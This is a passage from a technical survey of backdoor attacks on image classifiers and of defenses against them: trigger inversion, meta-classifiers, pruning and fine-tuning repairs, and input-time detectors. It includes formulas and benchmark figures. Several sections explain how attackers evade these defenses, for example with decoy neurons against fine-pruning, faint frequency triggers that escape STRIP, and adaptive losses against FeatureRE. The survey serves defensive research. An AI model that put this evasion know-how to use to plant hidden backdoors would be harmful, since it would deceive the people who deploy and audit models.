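A trigger that is hard to see in the image may be easier to find inside the network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's internal features and in its weights. WaNet, which warps the image, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, left small traces in the image, mixed traces in the features and mixed to large traces in the weights. No family of attacks left small traces in all three places.

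Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, based their method, FeatureRE, on a regularity in the features. They split the network after its last convolutional layer into a part $A$, which turns the image into features, and a part $B$, which turns the features into a label. In networks with backdoors from six different attacks, most triggered images produced similar activation in a small group of neurons, whatever else was in the picture. This makes sense, because the backdoor has to override the rest of the image. FeatureRE searches for such a group and for a change to the image that activates it:

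$$\min_{F,m}\ \ell\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t\big),\,y_t\Big),\qquad t=\text{mean of } m\odot A(F(x))$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x)-x\|\le\tau_1,\quad \text{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\quad \|m\|\le\tau_3$$

Here $F$ is a neural network that alters images, so the reconstructed trigger can add a pattern, warp the picture or recolour it. The mask $m$ selects features instead of pixels. The constraints keep the altered image close to the original, hold the selected features at nearly the same values from image to image, and limit the mask to 5% of the features by default. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting those values into the features of clean images produces the label $y_t$ more than 80% of the time. It does not compare labels, so the target label doesn't have to be an outlier.

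The test on CIFAR-10 used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The defender had ten clean images per class. K-arm is a faster method that makes the same assumptions as Neural Cleanse.

| Trigger | ABS (%) | K-arm (%) | FeatureRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Photo filter over the whole image | 83 | 50 | 93 |
| WaNet warp | 78 | 73 | 93 |

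FeatureRE found 18 of the 20 models with a photo-filter trigger, while ABS found 13 and K-arm found none. In a smaller test with SIG, whose trigger is a sine wave of brightness, FeatureRE found all ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. A small share of the features was evidently enough to activate SIG's backdoor, which counts against the idea that a wave must involve many neurons. However, the experiments did not include FTrojan, whose wave is far weaker than SIG's.

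FeatureRE still assumes a small mask, though over neurons, and an attacker can target that assumption too. Wang, Mei and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that adds a term to the training loss so that the trigger's features depend on the rest of the image. FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, but the attack also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. Unlike 3S-Attack, this attack requires control over training.

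### Unicorn: learning where the trigger is small

A trigger with a large mask in pixels may have a small one in another description of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore write the triggered image as

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ is an invertible transformation, and $m$ and $t$ are the mask and pattern after it. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. If $\phi$ is a cosine transform, the mask selects frequency coefficients. An attack that overwrites a few of them, as CYO does with Fourier coefficients, is then the equivalent of a patch. FTrojan adds to coefficients instead of overwriting them, but a low opacity with a large value of $t$ has nearly the same effect. A broadband trigger, however, would need a mask over most of the coefficients. Searching over frequencies in place of pixels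 would expose narrow-band triggers and still miss broadband ones.

Unicorn avoids choosing a transformation in advance. Two neural networks, $P$ and $Q$, approximate $\phi$ and its inverse, and the search adjusts them together with the mask and the pattern:

$$\min_{P,Q,m,t,m'}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde x),y_t\big),\qquad \tilde x=Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

The search has four constraints. $Q$ must undo $P$ almost exactly, the mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed image, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The fourth constraint uses a second mask, $m'$, which selects about 10% of the network's features. When the search combines those features from a triggered image with the remaining features from a different image, the model must still give the target label.

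The constraint on the features matters because the limit on the first mask excludes very little. Any fixed pattern, however widely it spreads over pixels and frequencies, has only one nonzero coefficient in an orthonormal basis that includes the pattern itself, scaled to length one. A flexible enough $\phi$ can therefore make almost any trigger look small, including a broadband one, as well as ordinary changes unrelated to a backdoor. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed the constraint on the features, the average ASR of the reconstructed triggers on one network fell from 94% to about 65%.

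With all the constraints in place, Unicorn's triggers worked much better than those of Neural Cleanse on attacks that do more than add or blend in a pattern. These are the ASRs of the reconstructed triggers for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse (%) | Unicorn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40 | 99.61 |
| Blend | 90.75 | 99.74 |
| SIG | 89.69 | 99.17 |
| Kelvin photo filter | 67.46 | 94.57 |
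| WaNet | 61.90 | 99.95 |
| BppAttack | 55.83 | 99.33 |

Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers with an ASR of about 90% for Blend and SIG, whose own triggers cover the whole image. A defender cannot conclude from a high ASR alone that a model has a backdoor, because a near-perfect trigger can also exist for a clean label, as it did for the aeroplane.

The tests also did not include a trigger placed on chosen DCT coefficients. SIG's single wave comes closest. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on the US research programme that helped fund Unicorn, lists frequency space among the spaces $\phi$ can represent, but the results it cites come from the same eight attacks.

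### BTI-DBF: working from the clean features

FeatureRE and Unicorn both must estimate a trigger's features without a triggered image to work from, and both repeat the search for every label. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* that these estimates are often poor. For an attack that gives each image its own trigger, they found that the network's features for the images reconstructed by the two methods differed markedly from its features for real triggered images.

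Their alternative, BTI-DBF, starts from what the defender does have, which is clean images. With $A$ and $B$ again the two parts of the network, it first looks for a mask $m$ over the features that separates those needed for correct answers from the rest:

$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(B(A(x)\odot m),y\big)-\ell\big(B(A(x)\odot(1-m)),y\big)\Big]$$

The model should classify correctly from the features that $m$ keeps and wrongly from those it leaves out. BTI-DBF then trains a network $G$ that alters images so as to preserve the benign features and change the others as much as possible:

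$$\min_{G}\ \sum_{x}\Big[\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-G(x)\|\le\tau$$

The reconstructed trigger for an image is $G(x)-x$. Neither formula includes a target label, so the defender needs only one search regardless of the number of labels. The formulas also contain no mask over pixels or frequencies, and the only limit on the trigger itself is its total size. The defender can use the altered images to retrain the model, or to train another network that removes triggers from incoming images.

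Later tests by other researchers suggest that BTI-DBF has difficulty with whole-image triggers, although in theory it should not. *REFINE* (2025) applied it to CIFAR-10 models and found that it recovered the BadNets patch, but that its trigger for Blend differed significantly from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested it on a dense whole-image trigger, with 5% of the clean data available to the defender. The model's predictions for the altered images were spread almost evenly over the classes, on both CIFAR-10 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes, so the reconstructed trigger had no consistent target. *Checkerboard* proposes that BTI-DBF separates the trigger from the content by position, which is impossible when they overlap everywhere. That explanation does not fit BTI-DBF's formulas well, since they separate features and not regions of the image.

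*BAN* (2024) offers a more convincing explanation. Nothing in the first formula limits the mask, and keeping more features generally helps the model classify correctly, so $m$ can fill up with ones. The term in the second formula that rewards a change then vanishes, while the term that penalises one remains, so the best $G$ returns every image unchanged. The model would give those images their usual labels, and on a test set with equally common classes its answers would be spread evenly, as in the checkerboard experiment. The match does not prove that this happened there. *BAN* constrains the mask in the first step, and the repaired version detected backdoors that the original method had missed.

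### Meta Neural Analysis: classifying whole models

A defender can also look for a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. In Meta Neural Analysis, the defender trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors of various kinds, and then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on a set of query images. That classifier scores how likely an unknown model is to have a backdoor. In the FeatureRE experiments, Meta Neural Analysis detected 16 of 20 models with WaNet's backdoor but wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean ones, while FeatureRE detected 18 and flagged no clean models.

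The method makes no explicit assumption about the trigger's size, but it depends on the backdoors in its training set. Zeng and colleagues tested it on models with smooth triggers, which contain only low frequencies, and measured an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.0776. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. At 0.0776, the method gave the clean model the higher score in about 92% of pairs.

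An AUC this far below 0.5 means that the scores separated the two groups but in the wrong order. Models with smooth triggers differed consistently from clean ones, in the opposite direction from the backdoored models in the training set. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.92 for smooth triggers, but it would spoil detection of the triggers the classifier already detects, and the defender does not know which kind the attacker used. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones might catch both kinds, provided clean models score within a narrow range.

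Zeng and colleagues instead added models with smooth triggers to the classifier's training set, which raised the AUC to 0.694. Even with these examples of the attacker's type of trigger, the classifier rated the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about 31% of pairs.

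## Pruning and fine-tuning the model

A defender can try to repair a model without first working out what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF can start a repair from a reconstructed trigger, but the methods below need only the model and some clean images. They assume nothing about which pixels or frequencies the trigger changes, but they do make assumptions about how the network stores the backdoor. The trigger can affect how the backdoor is stored, so these methods may not work equally well against patches and whole-image triggers.

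### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the BadNets finding that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images has fallen by a preset amount. A short round of fine-tuning on clean images restores the lost accuracy.

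Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the ASR drops sharply. After that, it starts to remove neurons that the model uses for clean images.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoored networks. The triggers were sunglasses in face recognition, a noise pattern added to recordings of spoken digits, and a yellow note on road signs. The backdoors stopped working once pruning removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. If the defender stopped after losing four percentage points of clean accuracy, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The road-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success, which makes it harder to defeat.

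Fine-tuning alone did worse on two of the three networks:

| Network | No defence (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Road signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because the neurons in these networks output zero unless their input is positive, and training adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one image activates it. If no clean image activates the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning doesn't change them.

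They also devised an attack on the pruning step. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons, trains the remaining ones on poisoned data and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. On the speech network, pruning alone now reduced clean accuracy by 55% to reach the protection that had previously required a 4% reduction. Fine-pruning still lowered the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for road signs, because the backdoor now shared neurons with clean inputs and fine-tuning could change them.

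### Does a whole-image trigger use idle neurons?

Photographs contain every frequency to some extent, so a neuron that detects a wave-like trigger will also respond a little to ordinary pictures. Whether it counts as idle depends on how much the trigger differs from natural variation.

Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve over clean images, and the trigger raises it by $d$ standard deviations. The neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold halfway between the average inputs for clean and triggered images. For $d=3.2$, the value calculated earlier for a faint broadband trigger, the neuron is active on only about 5% of clean images, so pruning would remove it early. Its average output is 70 times higher on triggered images than on clean ones. For $d=1$, it is active on 31% of clean images and its average output is only 3.5 times higher with the trigger, so it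 looks like any other neuron.

By this reasoning, FTrojan should largely fit the premise of fine-pruning. One of its two waves has the highest frequency in the image, where photographs have almost no energy, so a neuron tuned to that wave would have little else to respond to. The smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues optimised is a harder case. They built it from changes that push a clean network towards the target label, so it probably works through neurons that also respond to real images of the target class. CYO likewise uses frequencies that a clean network is already sensitive to. Removing these neurons would lower clean accuracy, and pruning would stop before it reached them.

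The decoy attack needs control over training, but an attacker who can only poison data could get a similar overlap by choosing such a trigger. Refool, which disguises its trigger as a reflection across the picture, may be an example. Wang and colleagues, who designed FTrojan, note that Refool resisted fine-pruning.

A backdoor may not need its own neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can encode the trigger in how strongly a neuron fires, or by suppressing neurons that clean images activate. Fine-tuning on clean images can reach these neurons, but it changes them only if the model makes errors on those images. It therefore changes little in a backdoored model that already classifies them correctly.

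### Neural attention distillation

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the model twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy on clean images, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original backdoored model, the student, then trains on the same images while also imitating the teacher's attention maps. An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. With $F_{l,c}$ as the output of channel $c$ in layer $l$, the map and the training loss are

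$$a_l(x)=\sum_c|F_{l,c}(x)|^2,\qquad \mathcal L=\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\sum_l\beta_l\left\|\frac{a_l^S(x)}{\|a_l^S(x)\|}-\frac{a_l^T(x)}{\|a_l^T(x)\|}\right\|$$

where $S$ marks the student and $T$ the teacher. The weights $\beta_l$ set how much imitation counts against correct labels.

NAD had almost no effect on FTrojan. Wang and colleagues report that the ASR fell from 98.46% to 98.15% on GTSRB and from 99.80% to 99.41% on CIFAR-10. Their general explanation is that FTrojan resists defenses because its trigger covers the whole image. This does not fit NAD well, because NAD never looks for a compact trigger.

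A more likely reason is that both parts of the loss use only clean images. If the teacher's brief fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place, the student imitates a model that still has it. A neuron that is idle on clean images adds nothing to either attention map, so imitation cannot correct it. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because patch triggers can also use idle neurons, and fine-tuning often removes their backdoors.

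When Wu and colleagues varied one of the weights $\beta_l$, which control the strength of the imitation, a low value did not reduce Blend's ASR, while a high value severely damaged clean accuracy.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) selects neurons to prune by how sensitive they are to deliberate changes in their weights, rather than by how inactive they are. According to Wu and colleagues, it assumes that neurons involved in a backdoor are more sensitive than others. A small weight change can make a backdoored network give the target label even to clean images, because the network already contains a route to that label.

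ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights $w$, and then solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on clean images and $b$ contains the biases, the constants added to the neurons' inputs. The inner maximisation looks for the most harmful change to the neurons, and the outer minimisation lowers the masks of neurons that make such harm possible. The defender finally removes the neurons with the lowest masks. The standard settings are $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.2$. A neuron can be fragile and still active on clean images, so ANP can in principle find a backdoor that fine-pruning misses.

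Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, tested ANP on patches and on SIG's sine waves. The network was a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, and the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training data. These are the results at a threshold of 0.4, with SIG's frequency given as the number of waves across the picture:

| Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Triggered images labelled correctly after (%) |
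|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 3 × 3 patch | 95.03 | 1.20 | 91.32 | 85.37 | 84.69 |
| SIG, 1 wave | 48.31 | 5.80 | 84.75 | 84.60 | 85.11 |
| SIG, 2 waves | 83.22 | 13.64 | 84.65 | 83.23 | 70.00 |
| SIG, 3 waves | 90.11 | 8.00 | 84.55 | 81.74 | 62.59 |
| SIG, 4 waves | 97.16 | 7.59 | 84.47 | 82.87 | 66.82 |
| SIG, 5 waves | 97.18 | 1.98 | 84.52 | 81.36 | 58.32 |

All five frequencies are low, since even the highest, five waves across 32 pixels, corresponds to a DCT index of about 10 out of 31. ANP disabled most of each backdoor, although the triggers with two to four waves kept a higher ASR than the patch. The ASR before repair rises with frequency, as expected if the natural variation in photographs masks the lowest-frequency waves. Wu and colleagues conclude that SIG also becomes harder to defend against at higher frequencies, but ANP's results on this network do not show that trend.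 After ANP, the five-wave trigger had the lowest ASR of the five at every threshold tested.

The last column shows a larger difference between the patch and the waves. After repair, the network classified images with the patch about as well as clean ones, but with five waves it got only 58% right and put about 40% into a third class. SIG's wave has a strength of 40 grey levels in these tests, which is enough to obscure the picture even for a network that no longer links the wave to a label. FTrojan changes pixels by about two levels, so it should obscure the picture much less.

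The low clean accuracy in the SIG rows is a side effect of the experiment. SIG poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. At a rate of 10%, it poisons 5,000 images, which is every aeroplane in CIFAR-10's training set. The network therefore trains on no clean aeroplanes and misclassifies nearly all of those in the test set. The same architecture reaches 93.90% accuracy without an attack, and losing one class in ten would lower that to 84.5%.

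The threshold is hard for a defender to choose. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the ASR of the 3 × 3 patch from 8.09% to 0.07%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.93% to 70.27%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy. ANP also relies on batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, and Wu and colleagues left ANP out of their tests on a VGG-19 network that had no batch normalisation.

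The same researchers tested Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger, which they called LF. At a poisoning rate of 5%, they singled out ANP for its good results on CIFAR-10 against all eight attacks, including LF and the 3 × 3 patch. ANP's results therefore provide little evidence that a smooth trigger alone lets a backdoor survive repair.

### I-BAU and FT-SAM

I-BAU changes the model's weights instead of removing neurons. It solves

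$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ is a single change added to all $n$ clean images. The inner step looks for the change that causes the most errors, and the outer step trains the model to give the right labels despite it. The two steps alternate, and the weight update takes into account that the worst $\delta$ shifts as the weights change.

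The search resembles trigger reconstruction, but it has no target label and no mask. It limits only the total size of $\delta$, which helps the defender when the trigger is faint. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, FTrojan's change to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.5, compared with 3.6 for the white 4 × 4 corner square. Any limit large enough to allow the square also allows FTrojan's change. I-BAU is less suited to WaNet, because no single $\delta$ can reproduce a warp.

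Wu and colleagues found that ANP and I-BAU both performed relatively well at all five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, except against a few attacks. Changing I-BAU's main setting made little difference to the ASR or clean accuracy for either BadNets or Blend, whereas ANP's results depended heavily on its pruning setting.

FT-SAM is fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights with a low loss on clean images, while FT-SAM also requires the loss to stay low when the weights move slightly:

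$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

FT-SAM allows larger perturbations for larger weights. The method is based on the observation that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, and this training tends to shrink them. FT-SAM computes the gradient on the perturbed network, so the gradient can be large even when the original network already fits the clean images.

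Wu and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss on triggered images rises when the weights of a backdoored model change. It rose steeply for BadNets and WaNet, but for LF and SIG it was flatter than the loss on clean images. They use this difference to explain why some triggers still work when altered, but it also matters for fine-tuning, which moves the weights a short distance. That should break a backdoor in a steep region but may leave one in a flat region intact. Consistent with this, they found that plain fine-tuning effectively removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors. FTrojan adds a fixed pattern to every image, as LF and SIG do, so a flat region could also explain why it survived NAD, but the loss comparison did not include FTrojan.

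### How much the trigger matters

Repairing a model depends less on the trigger's area than reconstructing the trigger does. Neural Cleanse has to find a small mask before it can repair the model, and its results varied widely between runs because the search sometimes missed the backdoor. ANP removed most of the backdoor both when the trigger was a nine-pixel patch and when it was a wave pattern covering the whole image.

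But how well a defence repairs a model depends on the trigger. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares defences on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. One defence cut SIG's ASR from 98.27% to 2.37%, but WaNet's only from 89.73% to 17.10%. Another cut SIG's to 26.20% and WaNet's to 1.09%, and a third had no effect on SIG's but cut WaNet's to 7.53%. Both triggers cover the whole image, so coverage cannot explain why the defences rank differently against them.

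Blend's low defence scores across the benchmark are the clearest evidence that a whole-image trigger can be hard to remove. Its advantage may come partly from how easily networks learn it. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, Blend reached an ASR of 56.11% on CIFAR-10, whereas the BadNets patch reached 1.23%. At 0.5%, Blend reached 93.30% and BadNets 50.06%.

A low poisoning rate also makes a backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. For LC, an attack that poisons only correctly labelled images of the target class, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before repair at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model fits the clean images less well.

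For LC, the likely cause is again the missing class. At 10%, the attacker has poisoned every aeroplane image, so fine-tuning must teach the network that class almost from nothing, whereas at 5% half of the aeroplanes are still clean. An attacker who stays at the lower rate avoids giving the defender that advantage, and an easily learned whole-image trigger allows an even lower rate.

The architecture can matter more than the trigger. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles, with the settings they used for their other networks. The ASR fell from 94.11% to 8.81% for BadNets and from 99.72% to 7.24% for Blend, but clean accuracy also fell, from about 95% to 42% and from 96% to 41% respectively. Those settings were probably too aggressive for a transformer. On the same architecture, repair with Neural Cleanse altered the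 BadNets and Blend models but left SIG's ASR unchanged at 92.60%.

### Backdoors that survive repair

A backdoor can survive a repair that removes some of its neurons. Wu and colleagues applied ANP to networks with SIG's backdoor and then plotted their internal features. At a poisoning rate of 10%, ANP had removed 466 neurons and the triggered images no longer formed a separate group. At 5%, it had removed 328, and the triggered images still clustered apart from the clean ones. Further training might reconnect that cluster to the target label.

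An attacker who controls the weights can design a backdoor to resist removal. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that alter the weights layer by layer to plant backdoors deeper in the network, where they are harder to erase. They also describe backdoors in pretrained networks that persist after a user adapts the network to a new task. The user has already fine-tuned the network on clean data during that adaptation, so a second round may do little more to remove the backdoor.

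Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in fine-pruning. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, which the attacker might have chosen so that the nearest good solution for clean images still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since fine-tuning would then amount to training the network from scratch, but they leave open how much is enough.

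## Detecting triggered images from the model's response

If a backdoor survives repair, the defender can still try to reject the images that activate it. Several detectors do this using the model's predictions or internal activations. They rely on the model responding differently to triggered images, for example by giving the same label however much the rest of the image changes. They do not require a picture of the trigger or rely on it being small.

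### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019; not the team behind DUBA) tests an image by laying a second picture over it. A good trigger produces the target label on almost any picture, so it should still do so after the overlay. If the image is clean, the overlay should make the model's prediction uncertain.

STRIP makes $N$ copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. For blend $n$, the model gives each of the $M$ labels a probability $y_{n,i}$. The score is the average entropy of these predictions:

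$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one label, and $\log_2 M$ if it spreads the probability evenly over $M$ labels (about 3.3 for ten). STRIP flags an image if $H$ is below a set boundary. Because $H$ doesn't take into account whether different blends get the same label, it would also be close to 0 for a model that confidently gave every blend a different label. STRIP therefore relies on overlaid photographs being hard to classify.

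The defender sets the boundary using only clean images. They fit a normal distribution to the images' entropies and choose the value below which, for example, 1% should fall. On a CIFAR-10 network with a small patch trigger, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the boundary was 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images fell far below it. These tests used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough on GTSRB, where STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

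A trigger evidently does not escape STRIP just by covering the whole image or by being nearly transparent. Gao and colleagues also tested a Hello Kitty picture at 70% transparency, laid over the entire CIFAR-10 image. Every triggered image had lower entropy than every clean one, but the gap was narrow, with a highest triggered value of 0.0024 and a lowest clean value of 0.0035. In another test they made a small trigger 90% transparent, which changes a mid-grey pixel by at most about 13 levels. With the false rejection rate set to 0.5%, STRIP accepted only 0.10% of the triggered images.

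FTrojan, whose waves typically change a pixel by about two levels, did escape STRIP. When Wang and colleagues ran their own implementation of STRIP on GTSRB, it flagged 2.00% of triggered images and 4.10% of clean ones, so it flagged clean images about twice as often. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 22.60% of triggered images and 10.95% of clean ones, which is better than chance but of little practical use.

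The boundaries in this test were 0.133 and 0.30. Gao and colleagues list the same two values for their own networks, where they correspond to false rejection rates of 2% and 0.5%, and they stress that each model needs its own boundary. Wang and colleagues say they searched for the best boundary, but their high false rejection rates suggest these values fitted their networks poorly. A better fit would not have made STRIP effective, because lowering the boundary to reduce false rejections could only have let more triggered images through.

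*STRIP* describes two other ways to evade the method that work even with a conspicuous trigger. The first is a trigger that works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues built one for seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with an ASR of 98.20% on those seven but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but a defender without triggered examples could not tell where to set the boundary between them.

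For the second, the attacker blends triggered images with clean ones, gives the blends random labels and adds them to the training set. The network learns to make uncertain predictions on the blends STRIP creates, and the ASR stays at 99.95%. However, the entropy of clean images also rises above 3.0, close to the maximum, which is a clue to the attack. FTrojan evaded STRIP without this training.

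### Why an overlay can disable a faint trigger

Wang and colleagues explain their result by saying that overlaying images changes the spectrum dramatically, so the trigger stops working. The algebra gives a more specific reason. If the triggered image is $x+t$ and the defender blends it with a clean image $z$ using weight $w$, the result is

$$w(x+t)+(1-w)z=\big[wx+(1-w)z\big]+wt$$

The trigger remains at the same frequencies, but at a fraction $w$ of its strength. With equal weights, FTrojan's shift of 30 becomes 15. The second image also adds its own coefficients, but photographs have almost no energy at FTrojan's highest frequency, (31, 31), so the loss of strength probably matters more there than the added coefficients.

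An equal blend also halves a patch's contrast, yet patches survive, probably because their effect on the network is much stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the network detects the trigger through one quantity that has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ over clean images, and gives the target label when that quantity is more than $3\sigma$ above its average. A lower threshold would cause too many errors on clean images. A strong trigger that adds $20\sigma$ still adds $10\sigma$ after an equal blend, so it always works. A faint trigger that adds $5\sigma$ works on 98% of unblended images. In a blend, it adds only $2.5\sigma$ while the natural variation shrinks to $0.71\sigma$, so it passes the threshold in about 24% of cases.

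In this simple model, the trigger's strength relative to natural variation matters, but its area does not. This fits the published results, in which the Hello Kitty picture covered as many pixels as FTrojan's waves but changed them far more. The model also suggests that the attacker faces a trade-off. Training the network to respond to weakened triggers would help the attack survive blurring or compression, but the trigger would then also survive overlays, making STRIP more likely to catch it.

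STRIP failed to detect another faint trigger in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024). The entropies of clean and triggered images were nearly the same, but the test used only 20 images from one class.

### SCALE-UP and TeCo

A defender can also disturb the image without using a second one. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all pixel values by several factors, caps them at the maximum, and counts how many of the copies keep the original label. It relies on the observation that predictions for triggered images change much less under this scaling than those for clean images. The method needs only the predicted labels, and one version needs no clean images.

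This premise fits a white square very well, because white pixels stay white when multiplied by any factor above 1. It is less certain for a faint whole-image trigger. Multiplying the pixels by 3 also triples the trigger, which should strengthen its effect, but any pixel brighter than 85 is clipped to 255 with or without the trigger, so the pattern disappears there. The amplified trigger would survive only in the dark parts of the picture. Whether that is enough to produce the target label would depend on the image, so SCALE-UP would probably work better on dark photographs than on bright ones.

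*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes TeCo, which applies ordinary damage such as noise, blur and compression to an image. For each kind of damage, it increases the severity step by step and records the step at which the model's label first changes. The label of a clean image should change at about the same step for every kind. On a triggered image, the label depends on the trigger, which may be much more sensitive to some kinds of damage than to others. TeCo therefore flags images whose recorded steps vary widely.

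Suppose there are five kinds of damage with five steps each, and a score of 6 means the label never changed. A clean image might score 3, 4, 3, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image that loses its target label after slight blurring but keeps it at any brightness might score 1, 1, 2, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

TeCo should easily detect a narrow-band trigger at high frequencies, since blurring removes it almost at once and a change in brightness barely affects it. A smooth trigger survives blurring about as well as the picture does, so its scores may look more like those of a clean image. Most kinds of damage would remove part of a broadband trigger's energy, but few would remove all of it, which might also even out the scores. These are predictions from the premise, and they depend on how much of the trigger the network needs.

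### Spectral Signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a method for defenders who have the training set and want to find the poisoned images in it. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a covariance matrix, which describes how the features inside a network vary from image to image, and not to image frequencies.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender then collects the features $R(x_i)$ of all training images with that label, usually from one of the last layers, and subtracts their mean $\bar R$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ in which these features vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

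$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. If the defender believes that at most 250 images are poisoned, the method removes 375 per label, to be safe. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) instead flags images whose scores are well above the average, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many are poisoned.

The poisoned images should stand out because they share a label with the clean ones for a different reason. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the images with a given label, and $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of the clean and the poisoned images. The covariance of the mixture is

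$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds variation along $\Delta$ only. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$, and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely when

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

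where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For a poisoned share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and for 1% about 24σ. The method can still work below this limit, but the proof no longer covers it.

An easily learned whole-image trigger can make the condition harder to meet, even though the condition does not refer to the trigger's shape or frequency. For example, 50 poisoned images gave Blend an ASR of 56% on CIFAR-10, but they would make up only about 1% of the images with the target label.

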